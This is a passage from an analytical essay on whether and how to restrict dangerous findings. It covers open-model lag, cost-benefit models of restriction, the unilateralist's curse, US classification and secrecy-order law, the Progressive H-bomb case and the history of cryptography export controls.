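| May 2026 | Epoch AI | overall | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | overall | about 3 months |

AISI's earlier tests found a gap of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity, so by its measure the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI uses different tests, so its slightly longer estimate does not show that the gap has widened again.

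The lag reflects borrowed knowledge as well as independent rediscovery, because developers of open models read published research, hire people from other companies and can train their models on the answers of closed ones. The figures leave out the stronger models that leading companies have not released, so the gap between the best open model and the best model in existence is probably larger.

If the formula applied here, a lead of three months would mean that nr was about four a year, a hundred times the figure for two groups at 2 per cent. At that rate, removing a single competitor does not add much to the lead. The best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing its weights, the lead would grow only from about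 three months to about six.

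## How to decide whether to restrict a finding

Most technical secrets come out eventually, so restricting a finding usually just delays its spread. Whoever makes a dangerous discovery must judge whether the delay is worth the drawbacks of restriction, and must do so before anyone knows how dangerous the discovery will prove.

### What to ask about a finding

The danger of publishing a finding depends first on what it adds to what is already public. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) advises biologists to treat a finding as high-risk only if it gives people a significantly greater capacity for harm than widely available information does. If a weapon requires several pieces of knowledge, the most dangerous one to publish is the one that is hardest to discover, which may be a practical technique rather than an experimental result. Publishing any one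 piece is less dangerous when more of the others are still missing. These judgements can go out of date, because a finding that is useless today may become dangerous when a laboratory method gets much cheaper.

The decision also depends on who might misuse the finding. If the only likely attackers are a few highly skilled groups, hiding something easy to discover achieves little, since they probably know it already. If there are many unskilled attackers, most of them might never think of even an easy idea themselves. A reading guide on information hazards from Nonlinear, an organisation that helps to start projects concerned with humanity's long-term future, gives the example of poisoned Tylenol capsules. People could have tampered with the painkiller for years, but a spate of poisonings began only after the idea was publicised.

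Defenders may need the finding too. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. A journal let them publish without the genetic sequence because nobody had a treatment yet. Withholding the sequence also limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other groups eventually received the bacterium, they found that the toxin was less novel than reported and that an existing antitoxin worked. Lewis and colleagues think wider disclosure might have done more good than harm.

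The next step is to estimate how long a restriction would last, which depends on how soon somebody leaks or rediscovers the finding. It also matters which decision can be reversed. The researchers could have released the withheld sequence a year later, but nobody could have withdrawn a published one. Restriction is not fully reversible, though, because a public argument about whether to publish creates an attention hazard that remains after the restriction ends. For this reason, Lewis and colleagues want scientists to consider the hazard before they do the work.

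Finally, authors may have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They can share a method only with people whose identity they have checked, publish a result without pointing out how someone could misuse it, or leave out practical know-how, as most papers do anyway. Each option has drawbacks, and Lewis and colleagues warn that they may fail as scientific knowledge becomes easier for outsiders to use.

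### A simple calculation

The main quantities fit into a small model. Suppose a restriction lasts T years and lowers the probability of misuse by Δp in each of them. Misuse would cause harm H. The restriction also loses a benefit b each year, such as treatments that come later, and costs C to run. If all the harms and benefits are in the same units, the restriction pays when

T(ΔpH − b) > C.

For example, suppose misuse would kill 10,000 people and the restriction lowers its yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points. The restriction would then save an average of 10 lives a year. If the lost research would have saved 4 lives a year, the net gain is 6 lives a year, or 18 over three years, before running costs.

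The restriction breaks even when Δp = b/H, which here is 0.04 per cent. If Δp is lower, the restriction does more harm than good, and extending it increases the net harm.

| Yearly misuse probability prevented | Net lives saved in three years, before running costs |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | −9 |
| 0.04% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 18 |
| 1% | 288 |

Hardly anyone could say which row of this table describes a real finding. Attacks with advanced technology are too rare to give reliable frequencies. Even a good record of attacks would not be enough, because Δp is the difference between the probability of misuse with publication and the probability without it, and we can observe only one of those two cases for any finding.

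One response is to average over the possibilities. Suppose Δp could lie anywhere from 0.01 to 1 per cent, with each factor of ten equally likely. The restriction then has a 30 per cent chance of doing net harm, but on average it saves about 52 lives, because the high values of Δp add far more to the average than the low ones. This supports the view of Lewis and colleagues that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution. But the benefits of research are uncertain too. In this example, the restriction no longer saves lives on average if the lost research would have saved more than about 21 lives a year, and the botulinum researchers could not have known how much research their restriction would delay.

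Averaging also gives strange results for the largest disasters. If H is a billion lives and b is still 4, the restriction breaks even at a Δp of four in a billion. Nobody can estimate such a small probability, so the model would justify restricting almost anything that someone could connect with a catastrophe.

It may be better to restrict a finding briefly and use the time to learn more. Suppose Δp is equally likely to be zero or 0.2 per cent, so the average is still 0.1 per cent, and a year's study would show which is right. Restricting the finding for that year and then releasing it only if it is harmless would save an average of 22 lives over three years, compared with 18 for restricting it throughout. Releasing it before the study would not work, because it would then be too late to restrict it.

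### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) tried to explain why publication makes some fields safer and others more dangerous. They were responding to a dispute about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Both OpenAI and its critics borrowed ideas from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these ideas suited AI.

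Publication helps attackers only if they can apply the knowledge and would not have got it anyway. It therefore gives the most help to those in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves. In AI, a new scientific insight is most useful to skilled groups, working code to less skilled ones, and the weights of a trained model to people who cannot afford to train their own. Publishing only the insight would therefore stop some attackers, but not the most skilled.

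Defenders gain from publication if they learn something they would not have found out otherwise, if a good defence is possible, and if they can get that defence to everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost. Software does well on all three conditions. Programmers can often fix a flaw completely within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. Attackers could also quite easily have found the flaw themselves, so publishing it after the fix gives them little help.

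In biology, there may be no defence. There is still no vaccine against HIV, for example, and a paper that helped someone make a virus that was equally hard to vaccinate against would do little for those trying to stop it. Publication might still be worthwhile if a treatment could follow quickly. Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better shelters.

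A defence can also be too expensive to adopt widely. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key systems, one building at a time. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, though publishing such weaknesses was normal in computer security.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to resemble locks more than software, because people can use it to exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and nobody can patch the human habit of recognising people by voice. Software that detects fake voices might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it widely could mean monitoring everyone's calls. Large technology companies, which do much of the defending, employ many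 AI researchers and so have less need of other people's papers. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They did not weigh this against the other benefits of publication, which could be larger.

They also rejected the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same result. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice for setting a rule, since otherwise everyone could use the same excuse. It helps less when colleagues will ignore the rule, as Fermi found when Joliot published first.

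The contrast between AI and software has weakened since 2020, because AI models now find software flaws. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, argue that this undermines the traditional case for disclosing flaws after a deadline. That case assumed that attackers did not know of the flaw, that the maker could fix it before they found it, and that they would need time to turn a published fix into an attack. That last step used to take days or weeks and now takes hours.

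Landolt and colleagues modelled the release of a new AI model as a race. Defenders must find a flaw, write a fix, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while attackers need only find the flaw and exploit it. When both sides got better models at the same time, attacks became more frequent and defenders were hardly better off, but attacks became less frequent when defenders got the new model first. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, they estimated that the best head start was 24 weeks.

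That figure is much less certain than it looks. A panel of simulated experts, all run on one language model, estimated how quickly each side could work. With one software flaw instead of two, the best head start was only 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues also chose a penalty for delay from the range in which a temporary head start is better than both immediate release and permanent secrecy. The general point that defenders need earlier access, not just equal access, is more convincing than the number of days.

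A head start is useful only while attackers have no substitute for the withheld model. Whether they have one is the main question in Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). A well-funded attacker may steal a model or use a foreign one, while a small organisation defending its own computers has to wait. Commey assumes, as in the formula for rediscovery, that each group finds a substitute at a constant yearly rate. With illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, 39 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would still be without a substitute after a year. Releasing the model then would therefore give new access to a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers. But it would also help opportunistic attackers, nearly all of whom would otherwise still have no substitute.

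Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 18 per cent of them. This fell to 8 per cent when Commey narrowed the ranges of the assumptions and rose to 32 per cent when he widened them. These percentages show that someone can reach very different answers from the same model by choosing different plausible inputs, which is also true of the simpler calculation above. They are not probabilities that a policy is right.

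### The unilateralist's curse

Even if everybody makes this calculation carefully and wants the best for the world, dangerous findings will come out too often when several people can each release them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem. Suppose N teams have the same dangerous finding and each has an independent probability p of wrongly judging that it is safe to release. The chance that at least one of them releases it has the same form as Grimes's yearly chance of a leak:

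1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each of ten teams has a 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 65 per cent. With twenty teams it is 88 per cent. The most optimistic team makes the decision for everyone. Auctions have the same problem, called the winner's curse. The winning bidder may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

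The simplest remedy is for the teams to share their evidence and discuss it. But they may not know who the others are, discussing the finding can spread it, and they may still disagree afterwards.

A team that cannot talk to the others can still allow for the curse by imagining that everyone else has decided against release and asking whether it would still trust its own judgement. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious a team should be in a simple case, where the true values of possible actions vary around zero and each team's estimate has a typical error of 1. If there is only one team, it should act on any estimate above zero. With two teams, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

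The third remedy is to let the group decide. Teams can follow existing laws and customs or hold a majority vote, and those who lose the vote must comply but need not agree. If six of the ten teams must agree before anyone releases the finding, the chance of a wrong release falls from 65 per cent to about 0.015 per cent. This assumes that the teams make mistakes independently, so a vote gives little protection if they all rely on the same flawed experiment.

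It also matters who votes. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people may be unable to release a finding only because they thought the research too dangerous to start. Leaving them out biases the vote towards release. There is also a moral case for including everyone the finding might affect, though it is hard to see how they could vote on a finding that must be kept secret from them.

Giving everyone a veto causes the opposite error. If a finding is safe but each of ten reviewers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, at least one will block it 65 per cent of the time. With the six-out-of-ten rule, the reviewers would wrongly block it only about 0.2 per cent of the time. A scientific paper can face several vetoes, from a co-author, a university, a funder and a journal. One party can also easily spoil a plan to keep something secret, as Szilard discovered.

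Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence.

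The objection is stronger for whistleblowing than for dangerous technology. Ellsberg's documents showed how badly the war was going, but they did not give readers a new way to kill people. The curse does the most damage when an action is irreversible and its greatest possible harm far exceeds its greatest possible benefit. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the curse affects people less if they understand their own fallibility, because they will already act more cautiously. But a single team that lacks this understanding can still release the finding.

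### A procedure for reviewing research

Some organisations have tried to turn these considerations into a routine procedure. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out one designed for the Meselson Center at RAND, an American research organisation. It covers the information a project produces, not the safety of laboratory work, and the project's leader fills in two forms at different times.

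The leader completes Part I with the research proposal, usually in less than half an hour. The questions cover whether the project might create an information hazard, who could exploit it, how bad the harm would be, and what benefits the world would lose without the research. If there is no hazard, the leader can skip most of them. The centre's management then decides whether to approve the project and may consult a panel of independent experts.

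Part II has 16 more detailed questions and takes about an hour. It is due within eight weeks of the start of the project and no later than its midpoint, when the researchers should know more about what they will find. They complete both forms again at the end, before publication, in case the work has produced an unexpected hazard.

The answers lead to a recommendation in five steps:

1. The researchers score several questions about likelihood from 1, "almost no chance", to 5, "almost certainly". They score several others about consequences from 1, negligible, to 5, catastrophic.
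2. They average the scores for likelihood and for consequences separately.
3. They convert each average to an "anchored" score for use in the matrix.
4. They find the two anchored scores on a five-by-five matrix, which gives a risk group.
5. They look up the action that goes with the group.

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data |
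| High | Proceed, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

For example, a study that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence is an intermediate risk, so its authors would publish their results without the method or sensitive data. Managers make the final decision, using both the matrix and the researchers' written answers, including those about benefits.

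Atanda and colleagues warn that the matrix works badly for unlikely disasters, because it can put probabilities of 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent in the same band. In the earlier example, these made the difference between losing 9 lives and saving 288. They recommend calculating expected harm directly in such cases. These may well be the most important cases. The lowest likelihood score combines two categories from an American intelligence standard that together run up to 20 per cent, and few people would put the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack higher than that.

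The procedure follows the advice of Lewis and colleagues to look for hazards before the work begins, and its repeated reviews allow for hazards that change. But Lewis and colleagues want researchers to compare how much a finding helps good and bad actors, then release it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. This approach can lead to more openness as well as less. They thought the warning value of a 2001 paper on mousepox had to be high to justify publishing it, because the modified virus killed vaccinated mice and the same change might let smallpox overcome its vaccine. For botulinum toxin they favoured at least limited disclosure, since the worst case was a terrorist weapon rather than a global catastrophe.

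RAND's matrix has no axis for benefits, so a finding that defenders urgently need gets the same score as an equally dangerous one that nobody needs. Only the managers' judgement can distinguish them. For an intermediate risk, RAND recommends publishing without the sensitive data, as the botulinum researchers did. A fixed procedure makes researchers less likely to overlook a hazard, and it takes the decision away from the most optimistic person on the team. But its managers would need to ask who else could use the withheld data to develop a treatment, and have a way to get it to them.

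## How states classify technical knowledge

A research centre can decline to publish a report, but it cannot stop outsiders from printing the same facts, whereas a state can threaten them with prison. The United States has several laws for this purpose, which differ most in whose knowledge they cover. Some apply only to the government's own information, while others apply to people who have never dealt with the government.

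### Ordinary classification

Most American secrets come under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. No later order has replaced it, and the nuclear secrecy regulations in eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) still cite it as part of their legal authority.

Only the president, the vice-president, certain agency heads and the officials they authorise may classify something for the first time. They must find that the government owns or controls the information, that it falls under one of eight subjects, and that releasing it could damage national security in a way they can describe. The subjects include weapons, intelligence, and scientific or technological matters that bear on national security. Officials may not classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security. They classify information as Confidential if they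 expect its release to cause "damage", Secret if they expect "serious damage", and Top Secret if they expect "exceptionally grave damage".

Instead of making this judgement, most people who mark documents carry over the markings from an earlier document or follow a guide that lists which facts are secret. They need no special authority to do so.

To read a classified document in the United States, a person needs a security clearance, a signed promise not to disclose it, and a "need to know" its contents for their work. The need-to-know requirement compartmentalises information. The most sensitive projects become special access programs, which keep their own lists of approved people. Some of these are "unacknowledged", meaning that even their existence is secret, and the Defense Department tells only a few leaders of congressional committees about the most closely held.

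An official who classifies something must say when the secrecy will end, normally within ten years and at most 25. Records of lasting historical value lose their classification automatically after 25 years, even if nobody has looked at them. Agencies can exempt information that would, for example, help someone make weapons of mass destruction, weaken American codebreaking or reveal the latest technology in a weapon. Most exemptions end after 50 years, but key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for 75 years or more.

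The order also partly addresses gradual disclosure by letting officials classify a collection of facts that are harmless individually but together reveal something new. This applies only to information the government controls, so it does not stop an outsider from compiling the same facts.

Britain has similar markings but long relied on a much broader criminal law. Until 1989, British officials committed a crime if they disclosed, without permission, almost anything they had learned at work. The Official Secrets Act 1989 narrowed the offence to subjects such as defence and intelligence. Members of the intelligence services still commit a crime if they disclose anything about their work without permission, even if the disclosure does no harm.

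The Soviet Union reversed the American presumption and required approval before publication. Its censorship office, Glavlit, had to approve almost everything in print. Before publishing a paper, scientists also needed a commission at their own institute to certify that it contained no secrets. Such a system can catch a dangerous idea before it spreads, but it also requires people to review every harmless paper.

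### Information that is born secret

Ordinary classification begins with an official's decision, but nuclear information can be secret even if no official has decided to classify it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data. As quoted in Physics World, it covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissionable material and the use of that material for power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the category and added weapon design. Data stay in the category until the government removes them.

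This is the "born secret" rule. Wellerstein, who wrote the history *Restricted Data*, points out that the 1946 text could be read this way because it did not exempt new information from outside the government. A physicist who has an idea about bombs at home may therefore be unable to discuss it legally.

The government rarely classifies privately generated information as Restricted Data. Under the current rules in the eCFR, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must make that decision in writing and cannot delegate it. The only known use of this power was in 2001, for a laser uranium enrichment method that the Australian company Silex had developed. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Generation and Review of Documents Containing Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data*, a document containing Restricted Data has no expiry date and stays classified until an authorised person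 declassifies it.

*H-bomb headaches* (Wellerstein, 2015) explains why officials usually leave outsiders alone. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear programme after the war, adopted a "no comment" policy in its early years. It generally neither confirmed nor denied outsiders' speculation about bombs, because objecting would tell them they had guessed correctly. The policy could defeat its own purpose, as when officials had "no comment" on one paragraph but commented on the next. The Commission also sometimes appealed privately to an editor's patriotism.

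The author's identity mattered as much as the facts. In 1950, *Scientific American* ran two articles on the hydrogen bomb a month apart. Louis Ridenour, a physicist with no role in nuclear weapons, wrote the first and could write what he liked. Hans Bethe, who had worked on nuclear weapons, wrote the second, and the Atomic Energy Commission got several passages deleted, including a basic point that Ridenour had already made. Ridenour's version was an outsider's opinion, but the same point from Bethe could have revealed to the Soviet Union that Los Alamos had found no short cut.

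The same reasoning can lead officials to guard facts that anyone can look up. In 2015 the Energy Department, which had inherited the Commission's powers, told the physicist Ken Ford to cut about a tenth of his memoir of working on the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. Nothing in the book struck Wellerstein as still secret, but the reviewer had to follow the classification guide. Ford published the book uncut. Wellerstein was fairly sure the government would not prosecute, because a trial would embarrass it and probably reveal more information it considered sensitive.

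### The Progressive case

The "no comment" policy failed most publicly in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had pieced together the general principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. He explained it in "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. He and his editors wanted to show that secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security and kept them out of the debate about nuclear weapons.

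On 27 February the magazine sent the Energy Department a copy and asked it to check the technical details. The department concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued on 8 March. The next day federal judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication.

The magazine argued that its information was already public and that other countries either had it or could get it. The government replied that the article had a core of new material. It also claimed the power to censor public facts if someone had combined them into something dangerous. The same idea was behind classifying collections of government facts, but here the government applied it to a man who had never worked for it. Bethe, whose own article the Commission had once cut, supported the government by stating that the design was not in the public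 literature.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the judge, Warren (1979), sided with the government. He could not find some of the article's concepts in public sources, and thought Morland had added something even to the public facts by recognising which ones mattered. He did not believe that anyone could use the article to build a bomb without a large industry and a group of talented scientists: "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive lines of research. He answered the argument that others would get the bomb eventually by saying that time itself can be very important.

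The judge reached his decision by comparing the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously harm the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. He proposed that a panel of scientists, journalists and a lawyer mediate between the two sides. There was no agreement, and on 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction, to his knowledge the first order of its kind against a publication in American history.

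This reasoning, like the simple calculation of whether to restrict a finding, can justify almost any censorship if the possible disaster is large enough. Warren did not estimate how much time the article would save a foreign government, or how long an injunction against one magazine could stop the secret from coming out elsewhere.

The secret came out within six months. Physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, listing published sources that revealed it. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers then printed it. When *The Progressive* asked Judge Warren to lift the injunction, he responded with a classified opinion, which the defendants were not allowed to read.

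Charles Hansen, a private researcher who collected information on nuclear weapons, then described the design in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. On 16 September *The Press Connection*, another Madison newspaper, published the letter in full, as the magazine recounted in *Wrestling with Leviathan*. The government dropped the case, an appeal court cancelled the injunction, and Morland's article appeared in November.

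Wellerstein notes that Morland's account became the standard public picture of the bomb, apparently because the government had confirmed it by suing to suppress it. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the question of whether the design had really been a secret if somebody without clearance could work it out. The answer depends on who was looking. Bethe and the magazine could both be right, because a determined amateur might assemble the whole design even though nobody had published it.

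Warren feared that publication would lead more countries to acquire hydrogen bombs. The next to claim one were India in 1998 and North Korea in 2016, and there is no public evidence that either needed Morland's article. This suggests that other countries had not been held back by ignorance of the design, though it does not prove that the article was harmless.

No appeals court decided whether the government may stop private citizens from publishing secrets they worked out themselves, without a leak. American courts presume that any order blocking publication is unconstitutional, and in 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to block publication of the Pentagon Papers. Warren distinguished that case partly because the papers were historical and no specific law covered them. Wellerstein thinks the government used Hansen's letter as a way to drop the case before a court ruled against it. The "born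 secret" rule therefore remains in force, and officials have a good reason not to test it in court again.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

Inventors who want a patent have to describe their invention to the government, so the government can intervene before the description becomes public. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office screens applications and shows sensitive ones to defence agencies. If the head of an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. The office then neither publishes the application nor grants the patent.

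The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. The mildest lets inventors make fairly wide use of their technical data but prevents illegal exports. Another treats the invention like other classified material, and a general order covers the remaining cases. Each order lasts a year, but agencies can keep renewing it. An inventor who discloses the invention despite an order risks two years in prison.

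An inventor can ask the Patent Office to lift the order, but the office forwards the request to the defence agency concerned. Under the U.S. Code, the inventor can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Inventors can seek compensation too, but Hansen (2026), a patent attorney, points out in *Your patent sucks* that it is hard to prove the value of something you were never able to sell. He also gives the most recent count, which follows the official figures collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

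| Fiscal year | Orders in effect | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | – | 18 |

New orders nearly tripled in 2024, mostly at the request of the Navy and the Air Force, but none applied to a private inventor. The growth therefore came mainly from the work of government employees and contractors, who usually expect some secrecy.

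Secrecy orders on private inventors are fewer and legally weaker. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) calls them constitutionally suspect because they restrain a citizen's speech in advance, the same objection that *The Progressive* raised. The courts have had little chance to consider it. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had invented a defence against heat-seeking missiles, sued over two secrecy orders in 2014, but the government lifted the orders and paid them $63,000 before the case came to trial.

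The Act applies only to people who seek patents, so those who care more about credit than royalties can publish instead.

### Research that the government pays for

Academic scientists usually want to publish, and the government pays for much of their work. In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring military technology from campuses and conferences. A National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, reported in 1982 that universities accounted for very little of this transfer. The panel advised the government to control a few narrow subjects and leave the rest open.

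President Reagan largely adopted this approach in National Security Decision Directive 189, or NSDD-189, in September 1985. It covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires control over federally funded research of this kind at a university or laboratory, the funding agency should use classification, and should consider it before awarding the grant. The agency may not restrict how researchers carry out or report unclassified work, except as provided by statute. The Bush administration confirmed in November 2001, after the September 11 attacks, that the policy still applied.

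The directive makes officials choose between classifying research and leaving it open, so they cannot fund open research and then quietly ask to veto publication of the sensitive parts. This protects scientists from vague pressure, but it leaves an agency with few options when an ordinary project produces an unexpectedly dangerous result. Few university laboratories have the clearances and secure rooms to continue once their work is classified.

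Export controls fall under the exception for statutes. The State Department licenses exports of military technology, and the Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use technology. Even explaining controlled technology to a foreign student in the United States can count as exporting it to the student's home country. Both departments exempt the published results of fundamental research, but not equipment, and a university can lose the exemption if it accepts a contract that lets the sponsor block publication.

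John Reece Roth, a physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to control drones with plasma. His contract restricted the project's technical data, but he gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to the data. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he went to prison on a four-year sentence. If the research had been open, with no controlled data from the sponsor, his students could have worked on it freely.

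### The attempt to control cryptography

The government tried almost all these powers on cryptography. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its members might be breaking the arms export rules by publishing and discussing work on codes. Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, was due to speak at one of the institute's conferences that October. Stanford's lawyers thought he would be easier to defend than his students, so he presented their papers while they stood beside him, and nobody prosecuted them.

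In 1978 the NSA obtained secrecy orders on two private inventions, a cipher device by University of Wisconsin computer scientist George Davida and a telephone scrambler called the Phasorphone. The inventors went to the press, and the agency backed down in both cases within months.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. At his urging, the American Council on Education brought researchers and an NSA lawyer together in 1980 to look for a compromise. The next year the group recommended that authors voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Many researchers took part, but some sent the NSA their papers only when they sent them to everyone else, too late for the agency to ask for changes before the papers circulated.

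Physicists had made a similar system work for fission in 1940, when most of them feared a German bomb, but cryptographers in 1981 had no such common fear. They also knew that the NSA's job was to read other people's messages, so it had its own reasons to want good encryption kept out of circulation. The agency could not have restored its old monopoly anyway, because public-key encryption, which GCHQ had discovered in secret, was already in print.

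Export limits had more effect. American law treated encryption as a munition, and in the 1990s companies could generally export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about a trillion. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser by trying possible keys for eight days on about 120 workstations and two larger computers. The American version used 128-bit keys, and searching all of them would take 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as much work as searching all the 40-bit keys.

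The rules were hardest to defend when they treated the same text differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could freely export a book containing the source code of several ciphers, but would need a licence to export the same code on a floppy disk. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad over the internet soon after its release in 1991. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of him after three years. While it was still under way, MIT Press published the whole program as a book, which anyone overseas could scan.

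Daniel Bernstein challenged the US export rules for encryption in court. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence to publish it. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a district judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on it. A panel of three appeal judges upheld her ruling two to one in May 1999. The full appeal court then withdrew the panel's decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

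The Clinton administration relaxed the export rules in stages. In 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use controls. In January 2000 it let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review, and let people post source code on the internet if they notified the government. That April another appeals court held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left a lower court to decide whether the export rules were valid. As in the *Progressive* case, the government changed course before a higher court could define the exact limits of its power.

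### Why nuclear controls lasted longer

Encryption was hard to keep secret because anyone who had a program's text had the whole product. By 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so US export rules mostly restricted American companies. Those companies wanted to sell strong encryption, banks and online shops wanted to buy it, and both lobbied against the rules, a commercial pressure that doesn't exist for hydrogen bombs.

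The cryptography controls did cause some delay. Strong methods were public by the late 1970s, but export rules kept the encryption in many ordinary products weak for another twenty years. An intelligence agency may well have thought the delay worthwhile. Weak encryption also outlasted the rules that required it. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could make many browsers and websites use the old export-grade keys, which by then were easy to break.

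Nuclear knowledge has not stayed secret much better. The principle of the hydrogen bomb has been in print since 1979, and three beginners at Livermore designed a workable fission bomb using library materials. Governments have guarded plutonium and enriched uranium more successfully, since producing them requires large plants that satellites can see and inspectors can visit. Secrecy about bomb design adds some delay, but it would add much less if governments did not also control the materials.

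Some nuclear secrets therefore matter much more than others. A description of how a bomb works is of little use to a country with no fissile material, but a cheap new way to make the material would weaken the control that still works. Groves applied roughly this rule to the Smyth Report. The laser enrichment method that the Energy Department restricted in 2001 is one of the important secrets, because a plant using it could be smaller than existing ones and harder to find.

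## What too much secrecy costs

Restrictions also hurt the people who impose them, because they keep information from colleagues, critics and citizens who might notice a mistake. A government or research group that judges its restrictions only by the leaks they prevent will hide more than it should.

### Kantrowitz's argument

The best-known statement of this view is *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), by the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz. He defined openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions. Openness also helps a country's adversaries, so he asked whether the country gains more from it than they do. He limited the question to military technology in a long peacetime rivalry, and he accepted some secrets, such as submarine positions.

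His argument starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science as trial and the elimination of error. Trial depends on unexpected ideas, which often come from young outsiders. Inventors whose superiors reject an idea usually have to win support elsewhere. They can hardly do this in a secret project, because they aren't allowed to share the idea outside it.

Kantrowitz then distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people defend for the sake of prestige, politics or money. In open science, people fight over cherished errors in journals and at meetings, where outside critics can join in. In a secret project, the dispute becomes a political battle that the side with more influence tends to win, although everyone still uses scientific language. Secrecy therefore does less harm to small improvements,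 which managers can plan in advance, than to large advances, which depend on finding mistakes.

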